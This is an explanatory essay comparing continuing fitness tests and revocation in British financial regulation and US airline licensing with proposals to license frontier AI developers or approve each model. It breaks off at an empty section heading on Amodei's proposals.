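# Continuing fitness tests and the revocation of licences for AI developers

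## How a licence can be lost when its holder stops meeting the test

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Some licences remain valid until they expire or the holder breaks a rule. Others are subject to a continuing fitness test, which means the holder must keep meeting the criteria for getting the licence. If the holder stops meeting them, or may soon stop, the regulator may restrict what the licence allows, suspend it or revoke it. Banks, nuclear operators, doctors and casinos face versions of this test in many countries, as do airlines in the United States. Proposals to license the developers of advanced AI borrow from these regimes because an AI company's models can change a great deal in the months after a regulator examines them.

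A continuing fitness test has six parts, and two tests that look alike on paper can differ in any of them.

- The criterion is what the holder must satisfy, such as competence, resources, honesty or an acceptable level of risk.
- The trigger is the event, date or measurement that causes the regulator to apply the test again.
- The strength of evidence is how sure the regulator has to be before acting.
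- The remedies are the steps open to the regulator, from a small restriction up to revocation.
- The procedure is the order of notices, replies and decisions, including whether a step can take effect before the holder has answered.
- The appeal is the route to a court or tribunal, and how much of the decision the judges may remake.

### The threshold conditions

British financial law has all six. A firm that wants to advise on investments, arrange loans or handle compensation claims in the UK needs a licence, legally called a "Part 4A permission". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees most other firms and how all firms treat customers.

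The continuing test applies from the day a licence is granted. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 55B* (2000), a regulator that gives or varies a permission must ensure that the firm "will satisfy, and continue to satisfy" the threshold conditions. The FCA's guidance, *COND 1.2 Purpose*, describes these conditions as the minimum a firm must meet to get and keep its permission.

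The conditions are in Schedule 6 to the Act. For a firm that only the FCA supervises, three of them matter most in the cases below. The FCA must be able to supervise the firm effectively (condition 2C). The firm's resources, including its managers' skills and experience as well as its money, must be appropriate to what it does (2D). The firm must also be a "fit and proper person", a test that covers its connections with other people, the probity of its managers and how candid it has been with the regulator (2E). A further condition is that its business model must suit its activities.

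These are broad standards, and Parliament could have written narrower ones. British bus and coach operators must show that they have a sum of money set by a formula based on the number of vehicles on their licence. As the tribunal decision in *T Harris Travel* explains, this obligation continues after the licence is granted, and the starting rule is that the official in charge must revoke the licence once the operator appears to no longer have the money. Such a formula leaves much less room for argument than "fit and proper". The FCA can also choose what to do when a firm fails the "fit and proper" test.

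### What "appears" and "likely" add

Section 55J of the Act allows a regulator to vary or cancel an existing permission if "it appears to the regulator" that the firm "is failing, or is likely to fail" the threshold conditions. Section 45, the predecessor of section 55J, had the same wording and was fully in force by December 2001.

The word "appears" means the FCA can act on its own judgement that a firm has failed the test, without first proving it to a court. It must give its reasons and be ready to defend them if the firm challenges the decision.

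The word "likely" lets the regulator act before a firm fails a condition. Suppose an advice firm's insurer gives notice that it will end the firm's cover in six weeks, and no other insurer will take the business. The firm meets every condition today, but a regulator could reasonably think it likely to fail one soon. The section does not attach a number to "likely", so how probable the failure must be is partly a matter of judgement. Together the two words let the regulator act on its own view of how probable failure is. Some of the information for that view comes from firms themselves, because a separate rule in the FCA's handbook requires a firm to tell the FCA immediately when it has information reasonably suggesting that it may fail a threshold condition in the foreseeable future.

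Section 55J also lets a regulator act when a firm has not used its permission for 12 months, or when acting is desirable to advance one of the regulator's objectives, such as consumer protection. A firm can therefore face a restriction even if it meets every threshold condition.

When a regulator revokes a licence for breach of a stated rule, it instead identifies the requirement, shows that the holder contravened it, and chooses a sanction. For example, under Part XIV of the same Act, a regulator that considers a firm to have contravened a requirement may suspend its permission for up to 12 months. Section 55J also lets the FCA cancel the permissions of mortgage intermediaries that have "seriously or systematically infringed" the rules on how they operate, and lists this separately from no longer meeting the conditions for a permission. Bahrain's central bank (CBB, 2016) likewise lists failure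 to satisfy licence conditions and violation of its rulebook as two grounds for revocation.

Failing the fitness test and breaking a rule are separate grounds for revoking a licence. If a firm's only qualified adviser dies, the firm may no longer have the people it needs, even though it has broken no rule. A firm that files one return a week late has broken a rule but may still be fit. In practice the grounds overlap, because the FCA treats numerous or serious breaches as evidence that a firm is not fit and proper. The distinction matters most when a firm's circumstances have changed but nobody has yet done anything wrong.

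### Quick restriction and slow cancellation

The FCA explains how it uses these powers in a handbook chapter, *SUP 6B Variation and cancellation of permission and imposition of requirements* (2025). It can limit the number or type of customers a firm deals with, forbid it to take on new business, stop it from holding client money or freeze its assets. When the FCA varies a permission, it may include any limit it could have put in a new one, in effect rewriting the licence as if the firm were applying that day. Any restriction should be proportionate to its aim. The FCA reserves cancellation for "very serious concerns" and for firms that have stopped doing regulated business.

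How fast the regulator can act depends on the remedy it chooses. Under section 55Y, a variation or a new requirement may take effect immediately if the regulator "reasonably considers" that necessary. The firm gets a written notice with reasons and time to reply, though the restriction may already be in force when it does. It can also refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal, the court that hears challenges to the financial regulators.

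Cancellation against a firm's wishes takes longer. Under section 55Z, the regulator must first give the firm a warning notice of what it proposes, and then a decision notice of what it has decided. Under Part IX of the Act, it may not carry out the decision until the firm's time to go to the Tribunal has run out or, if the firm does go, until the case and any further appeal are over.

In an emergency, the FCA can avoid the delay by removing every activity from a firm's permission at once and cancelling the permission later. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, did this in 2003 to a firm that had no professional indemnity insurance, according to the summary of *Eurosure Investment Services Limited v Financial Services Authority* (2003). The firm asked the Tribunal to suspend the notice removing its activities until it had heard the case. The Tribunal refused a month after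 the notice took effect, because it was not satisfied that consumers would be safe in the meantime. Once the FCA cancels a permission, it must also withdraw the firm's authorisation, so it may delay cancelling in order to keep supervising the firm while it winds down.

The Tribunal's powers depend on the type of decision being challenged. If a regulator suspends a permission to discipline its holder for a breach, the Tribunal decides for itself what the right action is. The Act does not list cancellation for failing the threshold conditions, or refusal of an application, as a disciplinary case. Here the Tribunal may only dismiss the challenge or send the matter back to the regulator with findings on the facts, the law, the relevant considerations or the procedure.

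In *Dr Saim Koksal v FCA* (2016), a case about a refusal, the Upper Tribunal held that it rehears the issues completely and may consider evidence that has emerged since the regulator's decision. It then decides whether, on the facts it has found, the decision was within the range of reasonable decisions open to the regulator. The regulator can therefore lose if it got the facts wrong, but if it got them right, it will usually win, even where the judges might have been more lenient. This means a firm whose fitness is in doubt gets a more limited appeal than one accused of breaking a rule.

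### A refusal

Ashraf Wealth Management applied on 20 April 2022 for permission to advise on investments and pensions, with its founder as its only adviser. According to the *Final Notice* (2024), the FCA refused because it did not think it appropriate for him to work with effectively no supervision. It relied on references from two firms he had worked for, and on an interview in which it thought he did not grasp how serious their complaints were. The FCA issued its decision notice on 14 March 2023, and Ashraf Wealth Management went to the Tribunal on 10 April.

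The Tribunal's findings went back nine years, to 2015, when the wealth manager St James's Place ended its arrangement with him. He had given advice without completing the required client reviews and letters, and had then fabricated documents for the company's internal investigation. A later firm withdrew his authority to advise on certain pensions because of the quality of his work. According to Laura Wiles in FIN.'s *Tribunal backs FCA refusal of authorisation application on fit and proper grounds*, the applicant firm argued that the old investigations deserved little weight. The Tribunal accepted that later good behaviour can lessen or even cancel out past dishonesty, but not that dishonesty ever stops being relevant. It also found that he had still not been fully open with the FCA about the fabrication.

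On 2 September 2024 the Tribunal dismissed the case, finding that the record would justify concern about both resources and suitability. The FCA confirmed the refusal on 3 October, almost two and a half years after the firm applied, and the firm had no permission during that time. Because the regulator must be satisfied before it can grant permission, both doubt and delay work against an applicant.

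### A cancellation

The position is closer to the reverse for a firm that already has permission. The FCA authorised Compensate Yourself Ltd, a Glasgow claims management company with a single director, on 8 June 2020. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to the company describes what followed.

In July 2023 the director contacted the FCA because she could not get into its online portal. After a call to help her, FCA staff ran background checks and found a criminal charge. They wrote to her in August and September, got no answer, and sent a formal demand for information in October. On 24 October the director pleaded guilty to being knowingly concerned in defrauding the tax authority of £191,520 in duty on 504 kilograms of tobacco. In early November she told the FCA that there was still no ruling and that she was not yet convicted.

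On 13 December the FCA wrote that it doubted whether the company met the threshold conditions and invited it to stop trading voluntarily. The company agreed, and the stop took effect on 18 December. If the company had refused, the FCA could have considered imposing the same stop immediately under section 55Y.

The FCA did not formally cancel the company's permission until 27 June 2025, 20 months after the guilty plea. A committee separate from the investigating staff had decided on the cancellation, and the FCA issued the decision notice on 21 May 2025. The company had 28 days to go to the Tribunal and did not.

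The FCA relied on the company's breach of its duty to report such matters, but did not cancel the permission as a penalty for that breach. It reasoned that a company connected with a dishonest director was not fit and proper and that, because she was its only director, it also lacked appropriate human resources. The offence dated from the early summer of 2019, a year before the FCA granted the permission, so the continuing test let the FCA reassess someone it had already passed.

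The checks began largely by luck, after a lost login. The duty to report had not led to any report, which is a known weakness of self-reporting by small firms. In the Koksal case, an FCA witness explained that the regulator does not supervise such firms individually and relies heavily on what they tell it.

Contested cases like these are a small share of the FCA's cancellations. In 2025/26 it cancelled the authorisation of 1,264 firms, according to its *Enforcement data*. Its routine grounds include unpaid fees, missing returns and unused permissions, so the total is a poor guide to how often it removes an active firm that wants to stay. The FCA can remove some inactive firms by a shorter route, which gives them no right to go to the Tribunal. In a *Notice of Decision* (2026), it offered V Tech UK Ltd only the chance to apply for an annulment.

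Across the year the FCA agreed 369 voluntary requirements, undertakings and directions with firms, and imposed 13 measures without agreement. No firm referred a notice of an imposed measure to the Tribunal that year. The figures don't show whether firms agreed because the FCA was right or because contesting the matter was not worth it. They do suggest that much of the formal power's effect comes from both sides knowing that the FCA will use it if they cannot agree.

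### Frontier developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Statutes usually define frontier models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. A frontier developer is a company that trains these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment.

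Suppose that a regulator examines a frontier developer in January and approves it. The staff are competent, the security is good, and the company's best model shows no unacceptable danger in tests. By May the developer has broken no rule, but it has a stronger model, which it uses only inside the company. This model can find and exploit flaws in other people's software on its own.

A regulator that could revoke only for a breach would have no ground to act. Wording like that of section 55J might provide one, depending on the test. If the test is whether managers are honest and able, the developer probably still passes. If its resources must be appropriate to its activities, as in condition 2D, it may have stopped passing since January, because security that was adequate for the old model may be too weak for one that thieves would want much more. If the test is acceptable risk, the regulator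 needs a way to estimate how much risk the May model poses while it remains inside the company. It also needs something to prompt a review, since at this point only the developer knows what the model can do. Once it did know, a regulator with the FCA's powers could order the company that same day to restrict the model to a few named staff, and take longer to decide about the licence.

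## The case for a developer licence that depends on continuing fitness

Some supporters of AI licensing want the law to treat frontier developers much as British law treats financial firms. A company would need a licence to train or release the most advanced models, and could keep it only while it met a broad standard of fitness.

Fines and lawsuits come after something has gone wrong, so they are of limited use once a foreign government has copied a dangerous model. A continuing test gives the regulator a reason to keep checking the developer after granting the licence, and the power to act on what it finds before any harm occurs. Supporters would judge the company rather than each model separately, because the same managers, security staff and testers are responsible for all its models.

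### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In testimony to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards" (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Congress did not create the agency. By May 2025, Altman was asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

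*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea in more detail. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They described a licence to release a frontier model widely that would be "granted and sustained" if the company showed that it complied with a set of safety standards. They also considered a licence to develop such models, since thieves could steal a model before its release and a company might only use it internally. To hold that licence, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. In a footnote, they added that a government could license either the activity or the company.

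They did not want all this at once. They thought only the highest-risk activities justified licensing, and that for the models of 2023 the burden might be out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that the industry could capture a regulator that lacked expertise.

Lawmakers have since adopted some of the paper's lighter measures, but not the licence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that nearly all of the rules require developers to secure their models and that many require incident reports. In 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law yet required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

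In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for an AI law. The text released by Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Their licences would depend on "maintaining" programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit companies seeking licences, and its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework did not become law, according to its entry in the legislative database AGORA, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S.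 AI Act*.

Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, compared several designs in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. A government could grant a single licence before development begins and set requirements for keeping it, or it could license each stage separately. Under the second design, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Smith thought the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency could run the system, and that speed might be the most important quality in any of them.

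The US did not adopt a licensing regime. By 2026, according to Lawfare, the executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

These proposals mostly make the licence depend on compliance with safety requirements. A fitness test also covers whether a company has the people, resources and honesty to keep complying when its situation changes. The closest working example is the test that American airlines must meet.

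### How US airlines stay fit

An American airline needs two authorisations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that it can fly safely. The Department of Transportation, of which the FAA is part, decides whether the company is fit to be an airline. The Department's *U.S. Air Carriers* describes a test with three parts: whether the managers are competent to run the service they propose, whether the company has enough money and a realistic plan, and whether its record suggests that it will obey the law. The Department calls this last quality "compliance disposition".

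Congress made the fitness test for airlines a continuing one in October 1978, in the Act that deregulated the industry. Under section 41110(e) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, an airline must "continue to be fit, willing, and able" to provide the service its certificate covers. If the Department finds that it is not, it must amend, suspend or revoke at least part of the certificate. The FCA, by contrast, may choose to do nothing. An airline can also lose its certificate just for failing to file the reports the Department needs to judge its fitness.

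If an airline intentionally breaks the rules, the same section lets the Department revoke only after it has ordered the airline to comply and the airline has failed to do so within a reasonable time. The Department does not have to give an unfit airline that chance to comply. It must still give the airline notice and the opportunity for a hearing before it acts, so this process is slower than the FCA's, which can restrict a firm immediately.

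The Department does not rely only on its own monitoring to notice changes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data to Support Fitness Determinations* (1992), an airline must file new data when it makes or proposes a "substantial change in operations, ownership, or management". The regulation gives examples:

- The airline moves from charter to scheduled service, from cargo to passengers, from short to long routes, or from small to large aircraft.
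- It files for reorganisation under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy law.
- A shareholder gains control of 10 percent or more of the voting stock.
- It changes its president, chief executive or chief operating officer, or at least half of its other key personnel within 12 months or since its last fitness review, whichever is more recent.

The airline must then supply what a new applicant would, except anything already on file that is still accurate. The required information includes its managers' experience, three years of accounts, pending investigations, and any fraud charges from the past ten years. The duty applies even when the airline needs no new permission, if the change substantially alters the basis of the last finding. For smaller changes, the Department presumes that the airline is still fit but can ask for more information if it has doubts.

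The Department can also limit a certificate from the start, for example to a certain number or size of aircraft. An airline that wants to grow past the limit must first show that it is fit to run the larger operation.

### Boston-Maine Airways

Boston-Maine Airways, a New Hampshire company that flew under the Pan Am Clipper Connection name, lost its certificate after asking to expand. In May 2005 its general counsel, John Nadolny, filed documents with the Department of Transportation showing more cash than the airline had. The Department's aviation office referred the case to investigators that August. Nadolny pleaded guilty in April 2007, according to the Department's *Former Boston Maine Airways Corporation Official Pleads Guilty to Falsifying Financial Documents* (2007).

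In February 2008 the Department warned the airline that it would revoke the certificate for inadequate finances, poor management and disregard for the law. The airline replied that these findings concerned only its plans for large aircraft, and asked to keep its authority for small ones so that it could sell the company. FlightGlobal reported that the Department refused, concluding that the airline could not show it had the money to fly aircraft of any size, and revoked the certificate immediately.

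The airline argued in court that Nadolny had acted alone and that the other officers had reasonably relied on him, but it lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Boston-Maine Airways Corporation v. United States Department of Transportation* (2009). The Department had reasoned that senior managers either knew the Department was relying on false figures and said nothing, which would show a poor compliance disposition, or had not followed the case closely enough to notice, which would show poor management. Either was enough to make the airline unfit, so the Department did not have to prove which was true. The airline had weakened its case by earlier describing its two most senior owners and officers as "riveted" by the proceedings. The judges upheld the revocation on this ground alone, without deciding whether the airline's finances were adequate.

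The case shows that a regulator can draw a conclusion about a whole company from one officer's fraud, and that a court will accept it. But the revocation came almost three years after the false filing. The FAA can revoke a safety certificate faster, as it did by emergency order with StarFlite Aviation's in February 2026. The FAA (2026) alleged that StarFlite's managers had falsified pilots' training records from 2019 to 2024, so even the emergency order came years after the alleged fraud began.

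The Department was also looking at Boston-Maine's finances because the airline had made a request. According to Business Journal Daily's *DOT Encouraged but Wants More Info from ADI*, a similar review followed when another carrier, ADI, applied to start daily passenger flights from an Ohio airport. The Department responded by questioning ADI's fitness for the charter flights it already ran, because its owner had not disclosed a fraud finding. An AI developer that can build a stronger model without asking anyone gives a regulator no such occasion to review its fitness, so its licence would need to include a duty to report.

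### Why judge the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the fullest argument for regulating AI companies instead of individual models. They would apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on advanced AI research, for example $1 billion. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States are developing frontier systems.

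Supporters of licensing developers argue that laws aimed at models need a way to identify the dangerous ones, and that the usual measure, training compute, works badly. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models but was almost certainly trained with less compute than that. Developers also constantly retrain their models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law about models has to define when a change produces a new one. A law about companies can instead require a developer to report regularly on new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using.

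Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that come from how a company is run rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug that has been shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does, which is one reason drug regulators concentrate on the product.

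They anticipate that a developer might split into several companies to stay below the spending limit. They answer that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms. They find it harder to answer the objection that smaller companies may eventually build dangerous models too. If that happens, they think regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough.

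Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument supports regulating the company, but it is not an argument for licensing. They take no position on what the rules should require, and the possibilities they list range from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants. A supporter of licences still has to show why the company should need permission and why a regulator should be able to take it away.

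### What fitness could mean for an AI developer

The airline test would need new content to work for AI. A regulator could use five criteria that draw on this test, the British threshold conditions and the licensing proposals.

The first is the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Smith suggests access controls, secure hardware and programmes to detect disloyal staff. The regulator would have to expect more of these measures as the models became more valuable to thieves.

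A developer's capacity to evaluate its models is the nearest equivalent of an airline's managerial competence. The regulator would check whether the company has the staff, methods and time to find out what its models can do. Smith would have developers test each model at regular intervals during training, before release and while it is in use. But he also described the science of evaluation as in its infancy, and noted that leading developers still discovered new capabilities after release. A company could therefore use the best methods available and still miss an important capability.

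The Boston-Maine case's reasoning about candour applies well to AI developers. Suppose that a developer's safety report leaves out a test in which its model broke into a computer network. Either the managers knew about the test, or nobody senior checked the report, and the regulator could act without proving which. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if dangerous properties in a model trigger the rules, companies have a reason not to look for them. A fitness test would reduce this problem, because failing to look would count against the company.

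Governance covers who controls the company and who can stop a project. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, that most of its directors were independent and that it capped investors' profits. A regulator that had relied on such features would want to know if they changed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He returned as chief executive within days, and five of the six directors left the board. Under the airline rule, a change of chief executive alone requires new data. ARI reported that each of the three leading developers had retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments over two years. A continuing test could require a company to explain such a retreat before it took effect.

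The test of resources for safety would differ most from its airline equivalent. The Department of Transportation checks whether an airline has enough money to operate without undue risk to its customers. A frontier developer may have billions of dollars and still give its safety staff too little computing power or time to test each model properly. The regulator would therefore have to examine how the company divides its resources, and so become more involved in how the business is run.

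### Whether a broad standard gives fair notice

A company that must be "fit" may not know what it has to do. It might spend a billion dollars on a model and only then learn that the regulator considers its evaluation team too small, which a precise rule would have made clear in advance. Vague standards also make it easier for an official to abuse discretion.

Supporters can reply that a broad standard becomes more definite with use. The Department of Transportation publishes an information packet that sets out the evidence it expects on management, finances and compliance, and its earlier decisions add further detail. In a 1994 order refusing a certificate to an applicant, ATX, the Department stated that it could hold key personnel accountable for problems they should have known about. Boston-Maine therefore had more than a decade's notice of the principle on which the Department revoked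 its certificate. The Department also told the airline what it thought was wrong, and considered the airline's reply, before revoking the certificate.

Under a precise rule, such as the compute threshold in SB 1047, a company could know exactly where the line was and keep a dangerous model below it. The faster the technology changes, the more often lawmakers would have to rewrite such a rule.

The reply is only partly convincing, because precedent builds up only as cases are decided. The Department of Transportation has decades of decisions about many airlines. A regulator of five to ten AI developers might decide one or two contested cases over several years, and the models would have changed completely in that time. It would have to rely much more on published guidance, and the first company to lose its licence would have few earlier decisions to learn from. The problem is smaller for candour,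 since any company knows not to submit false reports, and greatest for the capacity to evaluate, where even experts disagree about what is enough.

### From January to May

In the earlier example, a developer passed its examination in January and by May was internally using a stronger model that could hack other people's software. Under a rule copied from the airline one, the company would have to file new data, even though it needed no new permission, because the model had changed the basis of the January finding. The closest comparison is an airline that moves from small aircraft to large ones.

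The regulator would then reapply its criteria. It would check whether the company's security was still adequate, whether the company's own tests had found the hacking ability or an employee had discovered it by chance, how soon the company had reported it, and who was allowed to use the model. If the answers were good, the company would keep its licence, perhaps with a limit on internal use, much as the Department of Transportation limits the size of an airline's fleet. If the company had not reported the ability, the regulator could treat that failure alone as a ground for action.

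The regulator would never have to decide whether the May model was safe enough to use or release. An honest and competent company with excellent security could keep its licence while holding a very dangerous model. Supporters can answer that such a company is the most likely to handle the model well, and that the regulator can still restrict what the company does. But this means trusting the company's judgement about each model, which can be wrong even when the company is competent.

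## The case for approving each model and each significant change

American regulators assess the fitness of airlines, and the FAA also approves each type of aircraft. Even an airline with excellent managers may not carry passengers on a type that the FAA has not approved. Some supporters of AI regulation want the equivalent for models. They think the danger lies mainly in what a model can do, so a developer should need approval for each frontier model and again for each substantial modification, meaning a change large enough that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

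The approval would rest on evidence about the model, mostly from tests, and would end when that evidence stopped being good enough. This can happen even if the model stays the same. Suppose a regulator approves a model because it refuses to help anyone design a dangerous virus, and six months later somebody publishes a prompt that gets past the refusals. The regulator would no longer have its original reason for approving the model.

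A drug disaster in 1937 supports examining the product as well as the company. That year an American company began to sell a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections. As Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024), the company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A regulator that had examined only the company's managers and money might have found nothing wrong. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

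### Salvador's scheme

Salvador's proposal for AI adapts the process by which the FAA approves aircraft types. It would apply to any model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of compute, and it has four stages:

- Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. The application describes the model, the timetable and how the developer expects its capabilities to grow. The regulator also verifies that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
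- During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a "certification basis". The regulator lists what the model must satisfy before anyone may deploy it, and the developer plans experiments to show that it meets each requirement.
- After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
- If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions on which the developer may use or sell it, with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

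The process starts this early to guard against theft and unreported internal use. The developer also commits to its experiments before it has the finished model, so it cannot pick only the tests that the model passes.

Salvador thinks the AI industry suits this kind of regulation in some ways. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they all develop them in roughly the same sequence. But the scheme needs a complete list of what makes a general-purpose model safe to deploy, and a reliable experiment to test each requirement. Neither exists yet, whereas aircraft engineers already know what load a wing must bear. The report therefore urgently recommends improving evaluation techniques and starting to specify the requirements a model must satisfy. Its third urgent recommendation is to track more closely who uses large amounts of compute, since a developer could otherwise train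 a model in secret.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined approval regulation for AI with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a product needs a government licence, and the decision to grant it depends at least partly on experiments the regulator requires. A company that wants to sell must therefore produce the evidence, which is attractive for AI because developers know far more about their models than governments do.

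Carpenter and Ezell think simply copying drug regulation would work badly for frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define. Every box of a medicine contains the same molecule, but a developer can retrain an AI model or connect it to other software, and customers can adapt it further. One company may train the model, another run it and a third build a product on it, so it is not obvious which of them should need approval.

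Frontier AI also differs from drugs in the harms it can cause. A drug trial measures outcomes that doctors know how to look for, and gives the regulator an estimate of how often each occurs. Nobody has a reliable list of frontier AI's possible harms, let alone a probability for each, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. A drug's side effects also fall mainly on the patient who takes it, while a model that helps someone write a computer virus can harm millions of people who have never used it.

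Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing, though the FDA's history suggests that such learning can take a long time. The 1938 law gave the agency only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the limit to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

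### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device must normally go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its device's AI every few months could have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022 Congress partly addressed this problem by allowing the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

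In its guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks the maker for three documents. The first describes the specific changes the maker plans. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the new version, and includes the results each version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

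Suppose the FDA has approved a company's software for finding tumours in lung scans from two makes of scanner. The plan might let the company add a third make without asking the FDA again if the new version finds at least 92 percent of the tumours in a set of scans that were not used to develop it. If the new version finds fewer, the company must keep selling the old one. The company would need a new approval for the software to look for heart disease as well, because the plan does not cover that.

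An AI developer with such a plan could work at its own speed within the agreed range and would know in advance which test results mattered. That would be much clearer than a duty to be "fit". But the FDA advises device makers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can verify, and the changes must generally keep the device within its intended use, such as looking for lung tumours. A frontier model might be used both to write software and to plan a chemistry experiment, so its developer has no comparable boundary to stay within.

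### Certificates in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system, such as one that selects job applicants or identifies people by their faces. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A system that keeps learning after its sale can therefore change in ways its provider has already described without a new assessment, much as under an FDA plan.

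An independent organisation called a notified body assesses some systems and issues their certificates. Article 44 limits a certificate to five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and machinery, and four years for other high-risk uses. The notified body can extend a certificate only after reassessing the system. If it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal.

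This is close to a continuing fitness test for a product, but many systems fall outside it. Providers of most high-risk systems outside the existing product laws assess themselves, so they have no certificate to lose. General-purpose models have separate duties, set out in a code of practice, and do not need approval before release. Four years is also a long time when the leading models change within months.

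Nobody has much experience yet with withdrawing these certificates. The Act originally set the high-risk rules to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that were already regulated. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Self-driving vehicles in the UK

A car manufacturer can send new driving software to thousands of vehicles overnight. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human in control. The government judges safety against published principles, which must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

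Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for making sure it continues to pass this test. The company must be of good repute, have sound finances and be able to do the job. If the vehicle or the company fails to meet its requirements, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act thus combines a fitness test for the company with an approval for the product, and AI legislation could do the same.

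The comparison with human drivers also means the government does not have to foresee every change to the software. It can watch whether the cars crash or break the law, and compare them with decades of records on human drivers. This would be much harder for a general-purpose model. A careful and competent human is not a useful standard for a system that finds software flaws no human has noticed, and there might be no past records of the worst harms.

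### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing each advanced AI model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system and could block dangerous models. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI companies, would test the models. States could keep their own stronger laws.

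According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing*, Schiff had said in October that voluntary promises were not enough because of the profit motive and a collective action problem, since a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its competitors. Compulsory approval would reduce this problem within the United States, because every developer would have to pass the same tests before selling a model, but it would not slow down developers abroad.

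Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although President Trump has publicly preferred voluntary commitments. The bill's prospects are unclear. An Associated Press report of 4 December, published by WPXI as *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, found no consensus in Congress on what AI legislation should contain.

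The strength of any approval rule also depends on what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the evaluation. The Institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

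American drug law once had a similar weakness. Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA had not objected in time. Since 1962, it has had to wait for the FDA's approval. The MONITOR Act would make AI developers wait for approval too. A delay would then cost the developer money instead of exposing the public to an untested model, though developers with billions of dollars at stake would put great pressure on the regulator to decide quickly.

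### Amodei's proposals

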